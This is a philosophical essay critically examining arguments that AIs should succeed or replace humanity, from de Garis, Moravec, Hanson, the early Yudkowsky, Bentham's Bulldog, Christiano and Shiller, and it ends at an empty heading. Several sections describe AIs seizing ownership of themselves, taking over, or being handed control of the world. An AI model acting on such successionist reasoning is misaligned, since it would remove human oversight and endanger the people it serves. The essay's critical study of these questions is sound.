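For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing between them, until his friends called him a hypocrite and he declared himself a Cosmist. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he says that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy than artilects never being born, because one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He admits that this sounds monstrous, and that in human terms it is. In the opening chapter of the book, the Cosmists' figure is only a trillion trillion, and he does not derive either number.

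De Garis expects some future Cosmist leaders to be willing to sacrifice a billion people for one artilect, but says he is not that kind of Cosmist. When he asks himself whether he would continue if he were certain billions would die, he answers that his cold side would push ahead, but that he finds the idea repulsive.

Yet de Garis is willing to risk extinction because he thinks artilects are worth so much, and with numbers this large, human lives hardly affect the comparison. If an artilect were worth 10²⁴ people, then a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of creating it would be worth 10 billion people, which is more than everyone alive. His nightmares about gigadeath suggest that he doesn't really believe this valuation.

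De Garis probably based the rate on processing speeds, since he estimates that an asteroid-sized artilect would be roughly 10³⁶, or a trillion trillion trillion, times faster than a brain. But the capacity to compute is not by itself a reason to value something. Small children have many more synapses than adults, so by his method a toddler outperforms her mother, yet nobody thinks the toddler matters more for that reason. If processing speed determined worth, scrapping one of the supercomputers that nearly matched the brain would have been almost as bad as killing someone.

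De Garis could reply that intelligence is what matters, and that speed only makes it possible. Yet we don't think a brilliant physicist's life counts for more than her less intelligent brother's. Her intelligence may let her discover or enjoy things that he can't, and those things may be valuable. To defend artilects on these grounds, de Garis would have to say what they would discover or enjoy, but he says we are too stupid to know. If so, we also can't know that an artilect would be worth a trillion trillion of us.

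De Garis might have a stronger argument if he counted minds. He calculates that an asteroid could hold simulations of 10¹⁸ human brains, even if each neuron took a generous trillion bits. If all of them were conscious and had good lives, anyone who adds up welfare impersonally would have to give them enormous weight. But the value would then come from the good lives, and he says almost nothing about whether an artilect's life would be good for the artilect.

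De Garis says that humans are nothing on the cosmic scale and that our extinction wouldn't matter on that scale, but the same is true of artilects. A human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, his asteroid-sized artilect 10⁴⁰ and the observable universe roughly 10⁸⁰, so if being tiny makes us worthless, an artilect is worthless too.

### Geraci's reading

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads de Garis, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as heirs to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that tradition, good and evil struggle for the world, and believers feel out of place in it and look forward to a new world where they will live in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in books that promise an escape from our weak and mortal bodies into machines. He also thinks such promises help win prestige and funding for research.

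De Garis makes this reading easy, since he calls Cosmism a religion, hopes to be its prophet and predicts a terrible war between two camps. But the pattern fits his Cyborgs better than his Cosmists, because in the traditional story God saves the faithful, whereas the artilects might exterminate the Cosmists along with everyone else.

Like Kulveit's account of why successionism spreads, the resemblance doesn't show whether de Garis is right about evolved machines or atoms. Geraci's reading does more to weaken his claim about the worth of artilects, because de Garis offers little evidence for it except awe. People also feel awe at hurricanes and hydrogen bombs, so they can feel it at something powerful that isn't good. And if the awe comes from an old religious longing, Cosmists would feel it whether or not artilects were worth anything.

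## Machines as our descendants: Moravec and Hanson

De Garis describes a conflict between Cosmists, who side with the machines, and Terrans, who side with humanity. Some writers reply that there is only one side, because superintelligent machines would be our children. Parents haven't lost when their daughter becomes a better musician than they are, and most would be proud. If machines are our children in the same sense, humanity wouldn't be defeated by their rise but succeeded by its own descendants.

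### From Butler's letter to *Mind Children*

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler says that the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He asks who will rule the earth after man and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

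Butler expects the machines to treat us kindly, as we treat horses and dogs, because they will need us to feed them, repair them and build their young. Then he abruptly calls for a war to destroy every machine, and adds that if we can't fight it, we are slaves already. He is at least half joking, but he sees the weakness in his own prediction, which is that the machines will need us only until they can reproduce by themselves.

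In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) recasts humanity's successors as its children. He starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. Our distant ancestors got almost everything from their genes, whereas we also rely on a growing store of information in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs humans to sustain it, but machines do more of that work each year. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec calls this a genetic takeover. He borrowed the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first organisms were clay crystals, and that the ancestors of our genes at first assisted these crystals and then displaced them.

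Moravec also argues that we should welcome the change because machines could preserve what people learn. Our genes usually survive us in our children and relatives, but much of what a mind has laboriously learned dies with it. He expects people to live off the machines' work for a while and then fade away like aged parents, while the machines remember nearly everything about them.

Parents make way for their children because bodies wear out. Humanity doesn't wear out this way, since each generation replaces old people with young ones, and a forty-year-old with small children is not an aged parent whose time has come. Moravec's own language is also less peaceful than his picture. He says our DNA will have lost a race, and the human race will find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A ruler usurped by his own child still loses the throne, even though it stays in the family. In 1512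 the Ottoman prince Selim forced his father, Bayezid II, to give up the throne, and then killed his own brothers and several nephews.

### Hanson's general theory of descent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, means it literally when he calls advanced AIs our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved things are reliably wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He classes advanced AIs as descendants because they don't exist alongside us yet, and thinks people who fear them are applying the instinct meant for rivals.

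Hanson argues that AIs can be our descendants even though they have no DNA. He says "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of selection, which includes evolution by DNA as a special case. Selection can work on anything that tends to cause similar things later, provided they share the tendency, and those later things are its descendants. By this definition, you can have descendants by surviving until tomorrow, by making other people more like you (as a childless teacher does when her pupils copy the way she argues), or by creating something new that resembles you.

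Hanson applies the definition to some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others the same way, those pebbles are your descendants too, though they share very little with you and soon stop. An avalanche lasts longer, and a computer virus that could alter its own copies might start an even longer line. A novel has descendants if it leads other authors to write similar novels.

Calling AIs our descendants is therefore only a weak argument in their favour, since pebbles also count as descendants. Hanson's case also depends on how he ranks descendants. He says the ones most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in a broad range of circumstances.

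Hanson thinks advanced AIs will do very well on this ranking. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says developers are giving AIs tendencies to express and value awe, laughter, friendship, music, markets, law and democracy, and AIs will tend to pass these on when they help build better AIs. They won't inherit our DNA, but he thinks culture has been the main carrier of human behaviour for at least ten thousand years.

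Hanson compares AIs to people who might one day settle in space. He thinks it would be a mistake to confine everyone to Earth on the grounds that space is bigger and its people would eventually dominate. As long as no settlers exist, he argues, future settlers and those who would stay on Earth are equally our descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind over the other.

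This argument relies on partiality. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Partiality*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson's examples of partiality include favouring one's own gender, race, age group or nation. He accepts allegiance to a lineage but objects to people who give their allegiance to their own generation or to a particular kind of body.

### Whether inheritance creates a moral tie

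The pebbles show that causing something to resemble you doesn't by itself create a tie, and adding more resemblance doesn't obviously create one either. Suppose a stranger has read all your books and now shares your humour, politics and taste in music, while your son shares none of them. You might be delighted to hear from her, but you would still pay for his education before hers. A reader commenting on Hanson's post similarly complained that people rarely care about descendants as such, but care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans have in common.

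Creating a being that can suffer is different. In a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that our moral relation to robots with minds would be more like the one between parents and children than the one between human strangers. This is plausible, because if we created such a robot and shaped its character, we would be partly responsible for how its life went. But this relation would come from our having made something with moral status, so we would owe an artificial mind just as much if it found none of our jokes funny. We would owe nothing to an unconscious program, even one that had learned all our jokes. Hanson's definition doesn't distinguish between such a mind and such a program.

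The tie would also give us the duties of parents. Parents have to care for their children and eventually let them run their own lives, so Hanson has a point when he writes in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that keeping digital minds permanently servile looks a lot like slavery. But parents have no duty to die for their children's convenience, and nobody has a duty to conceive a child. John Danaher suggests that artificial offspring could add meaning to human lives, which is a reason to have them but not a reason for us to disappear afterwards.

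Deciding what sort of mind to create also differs from controlling an existing one. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who has strict moral principles, you haven't brainwashed Sally. Carlsmith adds that real AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing, because it doesn't create a mind from scratch. If an AI already has interests during training, its makers may wrong it by reshaping its character.

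### Whether selection gives a reason

Hanson says that fighting your descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake". It is a mistake only for someone whose aim is to leave descendants. A man could probably leave far more of them by donating to every sperm bank that accepts him than by raising two daughters, but he isn't mistaken to prefer the daughters. T. H. Huxley's point about the thief and the murderer applies to reproduction too. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The biologist George C. Williams thought Huxley had not criticized nature harshly enough, and concluded in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* that what is, in the biological world, normally ought not to be.

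In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson grants that you might not care about winning the evolutionary game, but says you must then accept that tendencies like yours will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. He asks whether civilization is better off with more altruistic acts today if that means fewer later. His question gives anyone who values altruism a reason to want altruists to have descendants, but not a reason to indulge descendants who aren't altruistic.

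It is also doubtful that selection favours indulging AIs at all. Suppose 100 people share a culture, and 10 of them each spend a tenth of their income on building AIs that learn from everyone's writing. The AIs will resemble the 90 who paid nothing as much as the 10 who paid, and the 10 will have less left for their own children. Selection spreads a habit when those who have it do better than those who don't, so among humans it favours the 90. One of Hanson's readers made the same point about adoption, arguing that a habit of adopting infants at random from the whole population would not spread by selection. A habit of building AIs might still spread among AIs that inherited it, but those AIs would carry on the ways of the builders' rivals as faithfully as the builders' own.

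Hanson's earlier warning about the colour purple also poses a problem for his own view. He says that if your actions make purple more popular, you may still be losing the evolutionary game, because the rest of what you are may be reproducing less than its rivals. AIs that kept our markets and music while human families died out might be an example of this. Hanson would answer that the AIs are inheriting as much of our culture as they can, and that encoding in DNA was always going to be temporary. But in the same post he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will value having more descendants. Friendship and laughter would then last only as long as they helped produce descendants, and the trait most likely to survive would be the tendency to reproduce, which bacteria also have.

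### Children who kill their parents

Parents can love a violent son and still call the police, and Hanson doesn't ask us to treat violent AI descendants any differently. He writes that we should want all of our descendants to thrive, including biological humans, and he finds it inexplicable that people expect digital minds to exterminate us. An AI that killed people would also do badly on his own ranking, which favours descendants who don't hurt the others, and he counts our children and our own future selves among those others. But he doesn't say how much each criterion counts, so it is unclear whether spreading across the galaxy could make up for a massacre on Earth.

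His case for indulgence therefore depends on a forecast that AIs will be peaceful. He thinks designers will shape them to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and that laws will restrain them as laws restrain us. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he describes a mild revolution in which AIs seize ownership of themselves and leave most other property alone. Because it is easy to make more AIs, competition would keep their wages near subsistence, so owning them wouldn't have been worth much. Humans with other assets could still do well.

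Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would keep working once AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson partly agrees. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he hopes that older minds might retire and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured if the world changes as much in a decade as it now does in a thousand years.

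Hanson has also likened conflict with AIs to conflict between human generations. A reply in the LessWrong thread *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* points out that humans don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. This is surely partly because children start out helpless and gain power slowly, so their parents are old by the time the children run things. AIs might become far stronger than us while we are still in our prime.

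The distinction between rivals and descendants also depends on timing. Hanson accepts that once Earth people and space people coexist, it might make sense to promote your own side. But if that also holds for AIs, we would have reason to be wary of them only after they arrived, when wariness might no longer help. He allows one exception before then, for people who expect their personal descendants to be less well suited to space. In an economy where minds run on computers, that exception would cover almost anyone who has children or wants them.

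### Panickssery's llamas and Hanson's likely answer

Panickssery's 2025 essay directly challenges Hanson with the example of apes that bred llamas for meat. The apes shaped the llamas much as we would shape AIs. Yet she accepts humans as the apes' heirs and rejects the llamas, because the llamas neither descend from the apes nor have their endorsement. She isn't attached to the present human form, and thinks she might agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. But she insists that she values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren, so nobody in the chain is merely a stage toward something better.

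Hanson would probably say that the llamas are a poor model for AI because they learned nothing from the apes. But Panickssery would object just as much if the llamas had grown up among the apes, learned their calls, tools and games, and then peacefully sterilised them. Hanson might object too, since he wants all our descendants to thrive.

His better answer is that even without AI, the human descendants Panickssery accepts may soon have values we find alien, and they may be far more powerful than us while we are still alive. He argues that human cultures have always changed, and that the pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. These descendants would come from us without our endorsement. The apes couldn't endorse us either, and our closest living relatives among them are now endangered, largely because of what humans do to their forests. If Panickssery thinks birth is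 enough without endorsement, she must accept cruel human heirs while rejecting kind artificial ones. If she doesn't, much of the ordinary human future may also fail her test.

She could accept that a human future can also go badly wrong. Carlsmith argues that if future humans would make a world we found worthless even on full reflection, we have reason to worry about them too, and no new reason to relax about AIs. Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost any being is glad to have its own values, even one that wanted to maximise suffering. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they didn't fix ours.

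Hanson and Panickssery both think the risk that AI causes extinction is low. Their factual disagreements are more likely to be about how much of human life AIs would carry on and how humanity would fare without AIs. Hanson expects the dominant world culture to decay and, within a few centuries, to give way to fast-growing groups such as the Amish. He thinks competition among digital minds could get cultural evolution working again. If he is right, refusing such minds would mean giving up a chance to reverse this decay, which Panickssery doesn't consider.

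Even if they agreed on all of that, and expected AIs to keep our songs and laws while the human population dwindled peacefully to nothing, they would still disagree about value, which evolutionary theory can't settle. Hanson asks whether it can really matter so much that some descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. For Panickssery it matters a great deal, because she wants there to be people who come from the people she loves, and a machine wouldn't become one of them by learning their songs. Her preference begins with her own family, so it also differs from the general loyalty to the species that Bernard Williams defended. It wouldn't persuade an AI, but she is addressing other humans, and she expects most of them to feel the same way about their own descendants.

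## Yudkowsky's early case for superintelligence, and why he gave it up

Hanson and Panickssery both argue from things they already care about, whether markets and laughter or their own families. In the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued instead that creating a superintelligence could be the right goal for now, even for people who have no idea what the right goals are. His reasoning was that people have often been badly wrong about what matters, and a mind far greater than ours might know better what is worth doing. He later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, and came to see his early plan as one that could have killed everyone.

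### An interim meaning of life

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that minds greater than ours would appear, and he called that point in history a "singularity" because nobody could foresee what came next. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalls reading this in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged 17, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it to a mailing list in *Sites* (1996), which gives its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

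*Nanotechnology* (1996), another message recommending the essay, estimates when the singularity will happen. It assumes that computers double in power with every 18 months of research. Once computers do the research themselves, a machine that thinks twice as fast needs only 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5 months, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … comes to 36 months, so computing power would become infinite three years after machines matched human researchers. The message estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that the computers of the day performed 10¹². That gap is about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the three years gives a singularity in about 2025. The calculation leaves out all the work that faster thinking can't speed up, such as pouring the concrete for a chip factory, but the moral argument doesn't depend on the date.

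In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." De Garis's Cosmists want an artilect because they think it would be magnificent, whereas the young Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence because he didn't know what was worth wanting. *Staring into the Singularity* had already defined smartness partly by what a mind finds obvious, as Yudkowsky reminded a critic in December 1996. A dog can't work out why its owner leaves the house every morning, though the reason is obvious to the owner. If the meaning of life is obvious only to minds greater than ours, we should create such a mind to find out what it is. Yudkowsky called the goal interim because superintelligence was a means to an end he didn't yet know.

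### The argument as a decision table

Yudkowsky admitted that life might have no meaning at all, but he thought this made no difference to what people should do.

| | Build a superintelligence | Don't build one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has value | Nothing is lost | Nothing is lost |
| Something has value | The superintelligence is likeliest to find it and pursue it | Humans go on guessing |

If nothing has value, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore that case. If something does have value, building superintelligence is better. So building it is never worse and sometimes better, and we don't need to know how likely each case is.

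Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 how he had answered people who feared that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He told them that if extermination was the right thing to do, they had no grounds for objecting to it, and that if nothing was right or wrong, building a superintelligence couldn't be wrong.

Yudkowsky thought the same reasoning would work on the machine. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a LessWrong post by an admirer of the old argument, quotes a passage in which he says that an AI that starts with no goals could reason its way to some. One reader objected that an AI with no goals would have no reason to do the calculation or act on the answer. The objection seems right, because a machine that sets out to discover what is worth doing already has a goal, which someone had to give it.

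Yudkowsky (1997) had noticed a related difficulty early on. In a message about boredom that February, he said he wanted an objective goal that justified itself, but thought people would have to engineer one instead of discovering it. The universe and conscious experience plainly exist and need explaining, but he could point to nothing comparable in ethics.

### The missing row

Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treats a new mind's benevolence as something its designers have to get right, and he told a correspondent that his FAQ was "a bit obsolete" given that work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligence should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. A greater mind still works out what to do, as in his original argument, but it now starts from human wishes.

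Yudkowsky explained the mistake in his reasoning in a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008. He had assumed, without noticing, that a thing is right only if some argument for it would persuade every possible mind. On that assumption, either such arguments exist and a superintelligence will find them, or they don't and nothing matters. But suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and no argument could persuade it to spare your daughter. Its refusal would reflect its goal and wouldn't show that her life is worthless.

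The table therefore needs a row for values that no amount of intelligence would lead a mind to adopt, and a column for people who would wait until they knew how to give a machine good values. The numbers here are invented.

| | Build now | Never build | Wait, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Something has value, and any great mind would pursue it | 100 | 10 | 90 |
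| Something has value, but intelligence alone wouldn't lead a mind to it | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Waiting scores 90 instead of 100 because it takes time and might fail. Assume that something has value, and let *r* be the chance that any great mind would pursue it. Building now is then worth 100*r* on average, never building is worth 10, and waiting is worth 90. Building now beats never building if *r* is above 10 percent, so the missing row doesn't show that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. But building now beats waiting only if *r* is above 90 percent. The choice therefore depends on an estimate of *r*, which the original argument didn't need.

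Yudkowsky (2008) draws a similar lesson in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He compares his younger self to someone walking into a minefield, and concludes that the only rule that would have saved him was to stay put until he knew the ground was safe, which is the opposite of what his 1996 slogan recommended.

### Intelligence and goals

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the principle behind the missing row a name, the *orthogonality thesis*. According to the thesis, a mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. There are a few exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A stronger chess program is better at winning, but its goal is still to win. A good con artist may understand a widow's loneliness better than her friends do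 and use that understanding to steal her savings.

Hall thinks human history suggests the opposite. He argues in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs, free of our animal heritage, will grow wiser and more moral than we are. He may be right about history, but the arguments against slavery persuaded people who already had some sympathy and sense of fairness to appeal to. Even if smarter humans are kinder, that doesn't tell us much about a machine that may have no human feelings.

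In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a machine with nearly all our values might not be enough for a good future. He imagines a mind with almost everything humans care about except boredom. It would find the best experience it could have and replay it until the end of time, across as much of the universe as it could reach. Even if that experience contained love, beauty and discovery, most of us would think the future had lost nearly everything worth having. He also imagines a mind that keeps our favourite feelings but doesn't mind whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without having any friends.

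Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm give some support to the first half of his case, concluding from a survey of work in psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify. But that doesn't mean losing any one part of them would be ruinous. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that humans are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and that most of us would be glad to lose that. Yudkowsky only needs to show that some single losses would be ruinous, and the loss of boredom is a good candidate. Even so, someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good, and that it counts impersonally, could see nothing wrong with endless repetition of the best experience. Yudkowsky would say that this shows what is wrong with the theory.

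Yudkowsky's view of ethics also changed. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he takes "right" to refer to roughly what humans would care about on reflection. On this view, a paperclip-making machine could know exactly what is right and ignore it without making a mistake.

### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and many of them would say that the machine is making a mistake. A view that goes back to Immanuel Kant holds that morality binds every rational being, and that a fully rational mind that sees an act is wrong will have some motivation not to do it. On this view, a superintelligence that saw no reason to avoid causing agony would be reasoning badly, which a greater mind should be less likely to do.

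Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays makes this more plausible. The man cares about his pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, even though the man has no false beliefs, and it is hard to disagree. If a basic aim can be irrational, then perhaps an overriding passion for paperclips is irrational too.

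Bostrom can agree with Parfit and keep his own thesis. Parfit's man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays might still be a superb chemist or general, because that attitude needn't spoil his predictions or plans. Likewise, a machine might be irrational in Parfit's sense and still outplan every government on Earth, and its irrationality wouldn't make the people it was about to kill any safer.

The realist therefore has to show that there are moral truths, that they give reasons even to a mind without sympathy, and that a machine can't become powerful without becoming able to respond to those reasons. If she succeeds, she restores Yudkowsky's original table, but that alone doesn't save humanity, because the moral truth might be that happier beings should take our place.

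To defeat the argument of the 1990s, people who accept the orthogonality thesis only need to show that the missing row is a serious possibility. In the table above, someone who thought the realist had a 60 percent chance of being right would still do better to wait. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that the machines people build will have terrible goals. That prediction requires evidence about how engineers make AIs and what the AIs learn. A system that learns to reason from human books might well pick up some human concerns too.

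### AIs that revise their morals

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, offers a more careful version of the argument from moral knowledge. He thinks people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. He expects such AIs to be wiser than people and more virtuous, because their makers can aim for virtue, which evolution didn't do. They could also make decisions fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

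He greatly fears that AIs will lock in twenty-first-century morality. Nearly every past society did things that we now find appalling, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything right. We would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had found a way to impose their values on everyone who came after them. He suggests that one of our own errors may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, who are almost all of the sentient beings alive and count for nothing in most decisions. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some humans are sadists.

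Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes three futures. In the best one, people and machines use the universe according to the correct values. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral theories. In the third, which he expects if humans stay in charge, nobody systematically aims at the good. He guesses that the second future is worth less than a tenth of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the second.

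On those figures, the unguided future is worth less than 1 percent of the best one. A handoff with a 2 percent chance of the best future and a 98 percent chance of a future worth nothing would then beat the certainty of an unguided future. But AIs with bad values might fill galaxies with suffering, which would be worse than nothing, and even a small chance of that could reverse the comparison.

He avoids the mistake Yudkowsky found in his own argument, because he doesn't expect intelligence to bring good values with it. Before any large handoff, he wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other aims. He also wants them to have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. If the handoff comes early, he would like humans to have a legal way to take power back.

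Bentham's Bulldog also disagrees with the young Yudkowsky about what follows if there is no moral truth. Yudkowsky thought that nothing could then be lost. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the AIs should act on a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up wanting the greatest total welfare, 30 percent would hold a person-affecting view, and 20 percent would think that adding a happy life is good only if its welfare is above some level. The AIs should then decide as a parliament would if its seats were divided in those proportions.

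It is less clear how anyone could check that the AIs were good at ethics. He suggests surveying professional philosophers, designing tests, and then asking the AIs whether there are moral truths. Yet he wants AIs to work on ethics because philosophers can't agree on the answers, and he expects the right answers to look bizarre to us. If the AIs concluded that they should fill space with vast numbers of lives barely worth living, the philosophers would have to decide whether this was a discovery or an error, and their own disagreements would make that hard. He compares giving humans a veto over superior AIs to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, but we can check that Carlsen is good at chess because he wins and everybody agrees on what counts as winning.

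He also considers people who wouldn't care about the moral truth if the AIs found it. Someone about to drink from a glass she doesn't know is poisoned has a reason not to drink, because she wouldn't want to if she knew more. Similarly, he argues, we have reason to do what we would care about if we reflected ideally, and if there are objective values, our ideal selves would care about them. This reply depends on the realist's premise. If ideal reflection would leave some people caring mainly about their own children, the truth about impersonal value gives them no such reason to hand over the future. Who must agree to hand it over is a separate, political question.

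### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

If values are easily lost, an AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want seems likely to leave a worthless future. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in 2018 by asking when such an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He thought this might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future 1, a good successor has to be worth at least 0.9. He guessed that the value of unaligned AIs' own flourishing might make up for about 25 percent of the expected value lost by failing to align them, though he said more thought could move his estimate down to 0 or above 90 percent.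 He thought some unaligned AIs might be good successors, but he doesn't seem to have expected a typical one to be.

Christiano warns against confusing an AI whose welfare matters with an AI that wants good things. We may owe kindness to a conscious machine and still have no reason to be happy with what it would do to the galaxy. Optimists often compare AIs to children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. A company could also design its AIs to seem lovable, and anyone who doubted them would then look like a monster.

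*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later post that takes up Christiano's essay, replies that people are often pessimistic about such AIs because they picture the paperclip maximiser, which it calls a stereotype. The criticism is fair, but Christiano didn't rely on the paperclip maximiser. He argued against people who think that no unaligned AI could be a good successor, and his example was a civilisation of aliens that evolves inside a computer simulation of a planet. If the aliens are as likely to be decent as we are, then giving them our world instead of risking extinction might be what we would want them to do if our positions were reversed. We could first test whether they would make the same choice for someone else. He admits that the plan is hideously impractical and sounds insane.

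One of his readers objected that these aliens would be good successors only because their values happened to be close to ours, so they would in fact be aligned. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its makers want, and kind aliens with plans of their own wouldn't be doing that. But the reader is right that we would be judging the aliens by values we already have, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid by asking a greater mind.

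Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if a good unaligned one were available. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking about what they want and hand over the universe later, whereas they couldn't take it back from an unaligned one. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would make much use of that freedom. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and he expects people to treat a superintelligence's moral advice the same way.

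## Shiller's argument for replacing humanity with happier beings

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that once we can build beings with much better lives than ours, we should choose to die out. His reason is that these beings would be happier than humans, and that humans are using the resources they would need. He doesn't claim that they would understand ethics better, or that evolution is heading towards them.

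### What artificial minds could be

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in any morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and see the beauty of a theorem. The claim that these minds could be conscious is the most controversial part of the assumption, and he defends it only briefly, in a footnote. He later warned, in *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* (2022), that society may take machines to be conscious when they aren't. If humanity replaced itself with machines it wrongly believed to be conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy the result.

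He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out our vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So our bodies decay, we want things we can't have, we give in to passing temptations, and we are cruel to each other. Designers might be able to avoid all this but not want to. A company selling artificial workers would care whether they were cheap and obedient, and might care much less whether they were happy.

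### From sparing future people to benefiting them

Shiller's main moral premise deals with a puzzle about choices that affect who will exist. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, Public Health England advised people returning from affected areas to wait three months before conceiving, because the virus can damage a fetus's brain. In *Reasons and Reproduction*, McMahan and Savulescu (2023) use the name Dom for the child a couple could conceive at once and Hannah for the child they could conceive later. The advice seems right, yet waiting does Dom no good, since he then never exists. If the couple don't wait, he has no complaint as long as his life is worth living.

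Large policies raise the same puzzle, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. A country's energy policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so in a century or two it will have changed who is alive. Those people can't say that a different policy would have made them better off.

Shiller thinks we should not improve our own lives when doing so would harm future generations far more than it benefits us. He calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, and most people who worry about global warming would agree with it. He also defends a Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so while sacrificing comparatively little ourselves. Both principles apply even if our choice changes who will exist.

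Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the first principle should accept the second. The usual distinction between making someone worse off and failing to make her better off is hard to apply when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose one policy leads to a population with a welfare of 60, and another leads to different people with a welfare of 90. Choosing the first policy neither lowers anyone's welfare nor fails to raise anyone's. It produces the less happy group, which we could call either harming the future or declining to benefit it. This is his best argument, and it is hard to answer without some way to establish what the future would have been like if we had left it alone.

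His other argument is weaker. Almost every important policy will do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything. That shows the benefits must count for something, but they might count for only half as much as the harms.

A different standard would block the step more firmly. *First, Do No Harm*, an article on the ethics of having children, sees merit in the view that parents need only choose a child whose life will be good enough. If we apply this standard to whole generations, it would be wrong to leave our descendants a ruined planet, but we wouldn't have to replace decent human lives with splendid artificial ones. However, the standard might also let us reduce a future of 90 to one of 60 for a small comfort, which the Nonmaleficence Principle forbids.

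### The parallel with choosing a child

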